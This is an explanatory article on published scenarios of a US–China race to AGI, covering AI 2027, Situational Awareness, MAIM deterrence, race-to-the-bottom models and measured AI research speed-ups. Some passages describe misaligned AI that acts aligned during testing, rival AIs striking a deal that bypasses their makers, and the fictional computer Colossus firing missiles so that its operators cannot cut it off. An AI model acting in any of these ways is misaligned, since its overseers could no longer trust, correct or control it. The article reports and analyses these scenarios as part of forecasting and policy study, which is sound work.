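# Published scenarios of a US–China crisis over artificial general intelligence

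## The scenarios and the ideas they rely on

Since 2024, researchers, forecasters and former employees of AI companies have published several accounts of how the United States and China might come into conflict over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. The best known are Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024); *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang; *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean; and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). In each, both governments come to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and the danger comes from both the technology itself and what the two states do to each other over it.

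Only two of the four works are scenarios in the strict sense of dated stories about how events might unfold. Aschenbrenner wrote a long argument that includes dates, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote a policy paper. Of the two scenarios, *AI 2027* is a forecast, while *AI 2040* describes what its authors want to happen, including a US–China agreement in 2029. If no agreement is reached that year, they will have lost an argument about policy, but their scenario won't have been a wrong prediction.

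### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The scenario writers expect it to follow AGI quickly unless someone intervenes, because AI research is cognitive work. A company with AGI could use copies of it to design better AI, which would do the same work faster, and the cycle would repeat. The rapid rise in ability that begins when AI systems do most AI research is called an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks hundreds of millions of AGI copies could make a decade of progress in algorithms in one year.

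*AI 2027* measures this feedback loop with an AI R&D (research and development) progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier already includes the time that experiments take to run, but it covers only algorithms, the methods that turn a given amount of computing into a better model. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to algorithms. It also gives an example of why such fast progress has to end. If human researchers alone would halve the cost of training a certain model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but the research would reach physical limits after 18 to 37 days instead of five to ten years.

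Compute is the computing power, chiefly in specialised chips, used to train and run AI. Engineers measure the amount used in floating point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. Most of the chips sit in data centres that draw as much electricity as a power plant produces, so a rival can find them, count them and, in the worst case, bomb them. Training produces model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The weights that Chinese spies steal in *AI 2027* take up about three terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Stealing weights can close a gap in software within hours but not a gap in chips, and much of the plot in these scenarios follows from that difference.

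A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers meant to give it. Developers can write down how a model should behave and train it towards that description, but they have no reliable way to look inside the model and check the result, so they have to judge it by its behaviour. During testing, a model that is waiting to pursue different goals may behave identically to one that has the intended goals.

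### The four texts

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI before he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of more than 160 pages that argues for an American-led effort to reach superintelligence first. He observes that training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow roughly threefold a year, and that further gains come from turning chatbots into agents that can act on their own. From these trends, he concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expects an intelligence explosion to follow and to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He warns that American companies guard their secrets so badly that China can take them. In his scenario, the US government steps in by 2027 or 2028 and runs The Project, a state-led programme to build superintelligence. He writes that the result will be an all-out race with China's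 Communist Party if things go well, or an all-out war if they don't.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their far shorter paper proposes a policy of deterrence. They hold that a state which sees a rival closing in on AI dominance will sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack if that is enough and by physical attack, for instance with missiles, if it isn't. Because every government can foresee this, they argue, none can safely try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend clear ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities and some transparency about the work done there. Two further parts of the paper cover keeping dangerous AI from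 terrorists, partly by tracking chips, and national competitiveness, including building chip factories at home. They directly contradict Aschenbrenner on one point, arguing that a crash programme like The Project would invite the attacks it was supposed to make irrelevant.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027* as a website with about a hundred notes and five research supplements. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," the team wrote, adding that it was not making recommendations. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 China's leader starts merging the country's AI work into one collective around DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. The US president responds with cyberattacks that do little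 damage, and both sides move military forces around Taiwan. By March OpenBrain has automated coding. A later system, Agent-4, speeds up research fiftyfold, but OpenBrain comes to suspect that it is misaligned, at a time when DeepCent is about two months behind. The story has two endings: humans go extinct if OpenBrain keeps racing, and a small American committee controls superintelligence if it slows down.

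*AI 2040* runs to about 90 pages, with more than a dozen supplements. Larsen was the lead author; Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo returned from the earlier team, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them. The AI Futures Project wrote in its announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story if the two governments had not acted. Instead, in 2029, the United States and China agree to stop racing. They locate nearly all AI chips, gather them in data centres that each side can inspect, and pause the training of new models. Training later resumes under a shared ceiling, with research methods open to all. In the mid-2030s the two powers keep AI at about the level of the best human minds and use it to work on the alignment problem. Each keeps the ability to put the other's chips out of action if the deal ends. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The team calls the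 scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it recommends only the signing of the deal; the later events are what it would expect to follow.

### How the 2027 forecast came about

The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the stretch up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. The team says it was not aiming for any particular outcome. The first ending was catastrophic, so the team added a second branch, from roughly the same premises, to show how things might go better. That branch took several attempts. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes to *AI 2027* that it was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. The two endings therefore have different standing as forecasts, since the team reached the first by repeatedly asking what would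 happen next and the second by asking what would have to happen for people to survive.

Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the material to make it engaging. The scenario drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises, and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself, and act out a crisis according to each role's interests. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. The project has run the game more than 30 times. Cyberattacks occur in every run, Taiwan is invaded in some, and the conflict grows into a world war in a few.

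Those results apply only to the second half of the story, because a game that starts with a narrow American lead and a successful theft can't show that either is likely. The designers say they chose that opening because April 2027 was the last moment in the scenario that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. *AI 2027* itself is more cautious, and describes everything up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows. Until then, it mostly extends straight-line trends. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story and progress departs from those trends. The team thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted.

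The title also caused some confusion. When the scenario came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the authors' medians, the dates by which each gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year comes well before the median if the probability peaks in the near future and then declines slowly over decades. The scenario therefore described a fairly fast case even by its writers' own estimates, which they have since changed.

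### Stories as a test of policy

Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave several reasons for writing a story. They argued that claims about the future are often too vague to be wrong, and that describing events month by month raises questions a writer could skip in a general argument. They also argued that dated predictions let others check years later who was right. They conceded that the task was impossible, as predicting the course of a third world war in 2027 would be, but pointed out that the US military still games out a war over Taiwan.

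*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project wrote while preparing the second scenario, gives a further reason for writing scenarios. Writers can test a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, something is wrong with the proposal. The project applies this test to the goal of beating China to AGI, borrowing the essayist Gwern Branwen's question, "then what?" If the United States has AGI and China is a year behind, the goal doesn't specify what Washington does next. A story has to specify whether it spends that year hacking Chinese data centres, bombing them, selling China a licence, or just enjoying the economic growth. The project also tests legal liability for AI developers. When OpenBrain distrusts Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind, a liability law does not settle what OpenBrain should do, though the project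 accepts that such a law might still be worth having for other harms.

In a draft of the second scenario, the United States and China agreed to a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it. The writers added a crash programme to develop that technology, and noticing the problem also led them to move verification up the project's list of real-world priorities.

At every step, the writer is supposed to ask whether each actor has already done what best serves its interests, and to give an explicit reason if it hasn't. One reader of the post objected that this fits badly with governments that act on impulse, citing the Trump administration's tariffs and export controls. *AI 2040* departs from the rule more openly, and on purpose. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while all the other actors behave naturally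 and try to thwart America when that serves their interests. The story therefore examines whether China would sign and whether either side could cheat, but not whether an American president would propose such a deal over the AI companies' resistance. An admirer of the plan, in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, calls this a fair choice for a positive vision but still asks where the political will would come from.

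In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) complains that rival proposals, including Aschenbrenner's and that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, have never gone through a public exercise of this kind in comparable depth. The complaint is fair, because a plan that stays abstract can seem to have fewer problems than one that spells out its awkward details. But even the test's inventors consider it only a minimum, comparing it to asking a builder for blueprints before awarding the contract.

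### Why a vivid story can mislead

The standard objection to all such writing is that detail persuades when it should do the opposite. Every added event makes a story easier to picture and also less likely to come true as a whole. Suppose a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Taken singly, each looks like a safe bet. The chance that all six happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times:

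0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 26 percent chance, so events will probably diverge from it at some point. Raising each step to 90 percent raises the total only to 53 percent. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed chain of events to be more likely than one of the events in it.

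The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It cites the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as likelier when they are easy to imagine, and admits that writers are exposed to it too after months of imagining one future. It calls anchoring on a single story perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Readers also can't tell from a story which parts the writer is sure of, because it is awkward to narrate that the United States nationalises AGI with 38 percent probability. As remedies, the project offers footnotes, outside reviewers and more scenarios with different starting points, and it has promised $2,500 for good alternatives to its own.

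The arithmetic is limited because a step can happen in more than one way. If a theft succeeds 80 percent of the time, and China catches up through its own research in half of the cases where the theft fails, then China catches up 90 percent of the time and the probability of the six-step chain rises to 29 percent. One alternative adds little, but alternatives at every step add a lot, so an ending much like the scenario's can be likely even if its exact plot is unlikely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, instead combines six critical uncertainties into five contrasting futures against which officials can test a policy. Using several futures guards against anchoring on one, but five short narratives leave less room to work out how each government would respond to the other's last move.

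Breaking the common plot into steps lets us ask how likely each one is and what could happen instead. *AI 2027* has the fullest version of the plot. Aschenbrenner focuses on the early steps; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on sabotage; and *AI 2040* focuses on the deal.

1. **Lead:** one country's AI project pulls far enough ahead to promise dominance.
2. **Theft or catching up:** the rival steals the model or builds its own.
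3. **State takeover:** governments take control of the leading companies.
4. **Sabotage:** each side tries to cripple the other's project, or threatens to.
5. **War risk:** the side that expects to lose considers force, with Taiwan as the likeliest place.
6. **Race or slowdown:** the leader decides whether to press on despite signs of misalignment.
7. **Deal:** the two powers agree on limits, or fail to.

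## Stories and warnings of an AI race between states before 2024

Most of these seven steps existed separately before anyone combined them into a US–China scenario with specific dates. Novelists had imagined rival machines and great-power wars. A few theorists had worked out why a short lead in AI might be decisive and why a race would make everyone careless. Writers cast China as the rival fairly late, in the policy debates that began around 2017.

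### Rival machines and invented wars

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, a North American superpower gives a computer called Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, then learns that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian. The two computers ask to be linked and are soon exchanging scientific theories too fast for either side to follow. When the governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is back. The governments restore the link, but the explosions still kill thousands. The two chief scientists then plan to disable the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, but Colossus finds out and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

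Jones put a Soviet spy among the senior staff of the American project, so theft and sabotage were in the story from the start. The two computers also reach an understanding that bypasses their makers, an idea that returns in the treaty the American and Chinese AIs negotiate in *AI 2027*. But the governments in *Colossus* aren't racing, since each learns of the other's computer only when both are finished. The president gives the machine control of the missiles at the beginning, so Jones never has to explain how a machine would acquire power.

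The Australian researcher Hugo de Garis spent years trying to build artificial brains. In *The Artilect War*, a text he turned into a book in 2005, De Garis (2001) predicted that humanity would split later this century over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. A war between the Cosmists, who want to build them, and the Terrans, who want to stop them, kills billions. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he argued that nobody would halt the work for the next 30 years or so, because machines that clean houses and teach children would be too useful to suppress. The later scenarios differ in that the two sides are governments that both want the technology and quarrel over who gets it first.

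The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which governments don't notice what is happening until it is too late. A secretive team inside a company builds Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing AI. Prometheus improves itself within a day and starts earning money from online piecework, then makes films and inventions. The team spends the profits on a media empire, uses it to slowly shift politics in the team's favour, and eventually runs the world. Tegmark's contribution was to turn an intelligence explosion into a plot and to show how better software could lead to world power without a war. But because his team has no close rival, it never has to choose between speed and safety under pressure.

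Meanwhile, novels about imagined future wars were reaching defence readers. In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), by the strategist P. W. Singer and the former journalist August Cole, China and Russia attack the United States, partly through compromised computer chips, and occupy Hawaii. Hundreds of endnotes link the weapons to real programmes, and Singer and Cole briefed Pentagon officials on the book. *2034* (2021), by the novelist Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis, begins with a clash in the South China Sea and ends with nuclear strikes on cities in both countries. AGI is not central to either plot. *AI 2027* resembles *Ghost Fleet* in form, with about a hundred notes, but its method came from Kokotajlo's earlier work.

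### The decisive lead

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, was among the first to ask how one would affect relations between states. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed a dispute over regulation between writers who wanted to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe and others who replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt. The second group sometimes cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, and Shulman examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

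Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out much of the storyline of later scenarios in an extended abstract. They worried that a government would launch an "AI Manhattan Project", gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and use it to start an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could then be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm that rival safely even if it had nuclear weapons. Military drones didn't worry them much, because a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. To judge how long a lead might last, they looked at when the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. They noted that spying had helped the Soviet Union build its bomb by 1949. They also expected governments to insist on controlling any system that could start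 an intelligence explosion.

They were pessimistic about treaties, arguing that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons but would find it harder. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers across whole countries. A state that cheated might also become too powerful to punish. The argument about punishment still stands, but the one about inspection is weaker now because training a leading model takes data centres that are hard to hide. *AI 2040* bases its agreement on that fact.

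Shulman and Armstrong had used the phrase "decisive advantage", but the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made it a technical term. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority in technology and other resources great enough to allow complete world domination. Whether the leading project gets one depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts compared with the project's lead over its nearest rival. If the explosion takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably advance side by side. In the later scenarios, the explosion and the lead both last months, a range in which Bostrom thought the outcome was hardest to predict.

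Bostrom also expected states to get involved. A government could nationalise a project at home or try to acquire one abroad by espionage, bribery, threats or conquest, and countries that expected to lose might strike first. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the American armed forces would sooner or later seize private AI work, unless they were already ahead in secret. It allows exceptions, for instance if the intelligence explosion surprises everyone or the developers move to a country where no one can seize their work.

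In Bostrom's book, a company or coalition could hold a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as easily as a country could. Others later applied the term mainly to countries. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay critical of racing, uses "DSA-AI" for the kind of system that race advocates want a large American national project to build. The comparison with mutual assured destruction, central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, was already in use by 2018, when Ramamoorthy considered in *Beyond MAD?* how to manage AGI development without endangering global stability.

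### *Racing to the Precipice*

Shulman and Armstrong had promised a mathematical model of the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented one simple enough to work through by hand.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

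Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams go on cutting corners until gain and cost are equal:

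*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. With two bitter enemies and *µ* = 1, each team settles at *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

When every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by *∆*, the second team can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by dropping its own below *s* − *∆*. Winning is therefore worth less than *s* − *∆* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to try to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than *∆*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. A leader with a margin of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) takes 30 percent of full precautions and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. OpenBrain has the same problem in *AI 2027* when DeepCent is two months behind, because any caution shortens its lead.

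In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the bigger risks. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
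| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, as does a technology for which skill matters more than recklessness. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

The surprising result is that a race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to cut corners on safety. This suggests that good intelligence about a rival's progress could make a race between states more dangerous.

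That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then state 1 beats state 2 with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning; at *m* = 20, it gives 98 percent. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless *m* is high, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, which raced against a German bomb programme that was going nowhere. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans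 would fail. The race scenarios, however, assume that small leads are decisive, and in that case the older warning about information survives.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from 2022, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their capabilities. So secrecy can be dangerous too, at least when competitors move repeatedly and could hold back together. The competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, and they can't steal from each other, attack each other or sign an agreement.

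Little evidence exists on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a repeated two-person game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and a player's general taste for risk didn't predict unsafe play. In an exploratory analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Players who were behind also took more risks, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment supports the idea of a race to the bottom, but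 it doesn't test the Precipice model, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster in that model hits everyone.

### China becomes the rival

The theorists mostly wrote about "teams" and "states". China gave them a concrete case in July 2017, when its State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world".

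Two months before China published its 2017 AI plan, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. It had beaten the South Korean master Lee Sedol the year before. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race in 1957. The comparison is a little too simple, since China was already pushing for technological leadership. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* places the 2017 plan after the industrial programme Made in China 2025, which Beijing launched before either match.

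Lee argued that AI was moving from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which China's data and hard-driving entrepreneurs would count for more than brilliant research. He thought AGI was probably decades away. His book was about markets and jobs, so it supports the idea of China as a serious competitor but not of a race to superintelligence.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, brought the rivalry into official US policymaking. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and working with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Most of the report dealt with military and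 economic uses of AI that were already foreseeable, but it also treated chips as a way for one state to hold another back, an idea on which the later scenarios depend.

Some researchers objected early on to describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They argued that the rhetoric can make cooperation harder and crowd out discussion of what AI is for, even if nobody is racing. An actual race adds pressure to cut corners on safety, and a victory could concentrate power in very few hands. They wrote the paper in November 2017, a few months after Beijing's plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since turned to the technology industry's part in spreading the idea of a race, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports.

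### *What 2026 looks like*

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a blog post from August 2021, is the direct predecessor of *AI 2027*. It covered the years 2022 to 2026 period by period, a method his team later reused. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such vignettes while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He complained that most stories are written backwards from an ending, and he expected real events to diverge quickly from his own story.

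China has only a small part in *What 2026 looks like*. In the 2024 chapter, it is in a "full-on chip battle" with the United States, but the export controls and tariffs do little to slow hardware progress, partly because AI now helps to design chips. In reality, as *Introducing AI 2027* points out, the United States restricted chip exports in late 2022. In the scenario, China's Communist Party uses AI for propaganda and censorship more eagerly than Western countries do. Pleased with the results in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, it privately brings forward its estimate of when it can safely annex Taiwan. By 2026 the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, one of them under the Party, and Chinese chatbots are generally less advanced than the best Western ones.

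The two governments do not race to AGI in these chapters. China does not steal model weights, and neither state takes over its AI companies or sabotages the other's. Kokotajlo was more worried about how AI persuasion would affect politics within countries, though he later said this worry had eased a little.

Kokotajlo's post stops at 2026 because he found the next chapter too hard to write. In a later note, he explained that the midpoint of his AI timelines was around 2029 when he wrote the post, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He wanted this on record because he suspected that many readers who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. He wrote the 2027 draft before he had published anything about a US–China race to AGI.

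## Why a lead of months is treated as decisive

Shulman and Armstrong suggested in 2011 that a state a few months behind in an intelligence explosion could be many generations behind in technology. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* put numbers on that idea, and most of what happens in their scenarios depends on it. If a two-month lead meant only two months of progress at the usual pace, nobody would have much reason to steal a model to catch up or skip safety tests to stay ahead.

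The argument that a lead of months would be decisive combines three claims: AI research speeds up sharply once AI does most of it, the leading country stays ahead during the speed-up, and better software brings military dominance. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false. Researchers have begun to measure the speed-up, but the claims about a lasting lead and military dominance still rest mostly on argument.

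### Aschenbrenner's powers of ten

Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of computing that training a model would have needed if algorithms had not improved. Ten times the computing and algorithms ten times as efficient together give a hundred times the effective compute, or two orders of magnitude (powers of ten). He estimates that computing and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. By his count, the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 took four and a half to six orders of magnitude. He expected about five more by the end of 2027, enough for another step of that size, which he thought would produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

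Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. At the human rate of half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress would make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. He concedes that the automated researchers would be short of chips for experiments, but replies that his argument requires only a tenfold speed-up from a vastly larger workforce.

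Aschenbrenner illustrates the military advantage he expects from superintelligence with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and argues that superintelligence could open a similar gap within a few years. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. Better sensors might find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and mass-produced interceptors might shoot down any remaining missiles.

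### What two months are worth in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* reaches a similar conclusion using the AI R&D progress multiplier. A rival two months behind lacks whatever the leader has discovered in the past two months, so the gap in progress grows with the leader's speed. The table shows that gap in months of progress at the ordinary human pace. The last column gives a smaller figure for overall AI progress, because algorithms supply only about half of normal progress and computing still grows at its usual rate.

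| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | Two-month lag, algorithms only | Two-month lag, all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 8 months | 5 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 50 months | 26 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 100 months | 51 months |

A rival two months behind therefore lags by three months of algorithmic research in early 2026 and by more than eight years of it in September 2027. The figures for the later dates are slightly too high because they are calculated as if the multiplier had already reached its new level two months earlier. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so the August gap is nearer three years than four.

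In August DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 because its AI is weaker and it is short of chips. At that speed it needs about three and a half months to match OpenBrain's progress over the previous two. If OpenBrain's multiplier stays at 25, the company gains another seven years of ordinary research progress in that time. A small lead therefore grows without further theft, sabotage or luck.

The team concedes that diminishing returns would eventually stop this. Suppose the limit in its own example, five to ten years of ordinary research, applied to the whole race. OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 50, would reach it in five to ten weeks, and DeepCent, with a multiplier of 10, in six to twelve months. Their algorithms would then be equally good, and the side with more chips would be ahead. A new kind of AI could raise the limit, and OpenBrain does find new methods in the story. But if the limit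 is fixed, the huge lead in the table lasts less than a year, and the leader has to turn it into a lasting advantage within that time.

### How much AI already speeds up research

Early critics doubted that AI could do research at all. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued against Aschenbrenner that language models can't reason, that good training data would run short, and that a research system that fabricated even a few results would soon be building on them. Models trained to reason step by step appeared within months, and the flat denial that models could reason did not last. Kannegieter's observation that much expertise has never been written down has held up better, since it applies to a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running. He also warned that leaders who believe the race will settle everything within a few years could justify almost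 anything to win it.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* drew a more technical objection. The team relied on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from then on. One version of the model also made each doubling 10 percent faster than the last. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objected that such a curve reaches infinity at a fixed date and that the team had little basis for choosing it. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 36:

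4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The model predicts success within 40 months no matter how demanding the final task is. The team moved its median back by a year and a half in July 2025, and later replaced a published graph after finding that it had drawn the curve incorrectly. The objection weakens the case for 2027 as a date, but has less bearing on how fast research would go once AI had automated coding.

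The most direct evidence on that point comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a small team at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, for eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 if METR includes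 other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more help from AI than it seems to. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If algorithms and computing each supply half of normal progress, and computing grows no faster, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run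 out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

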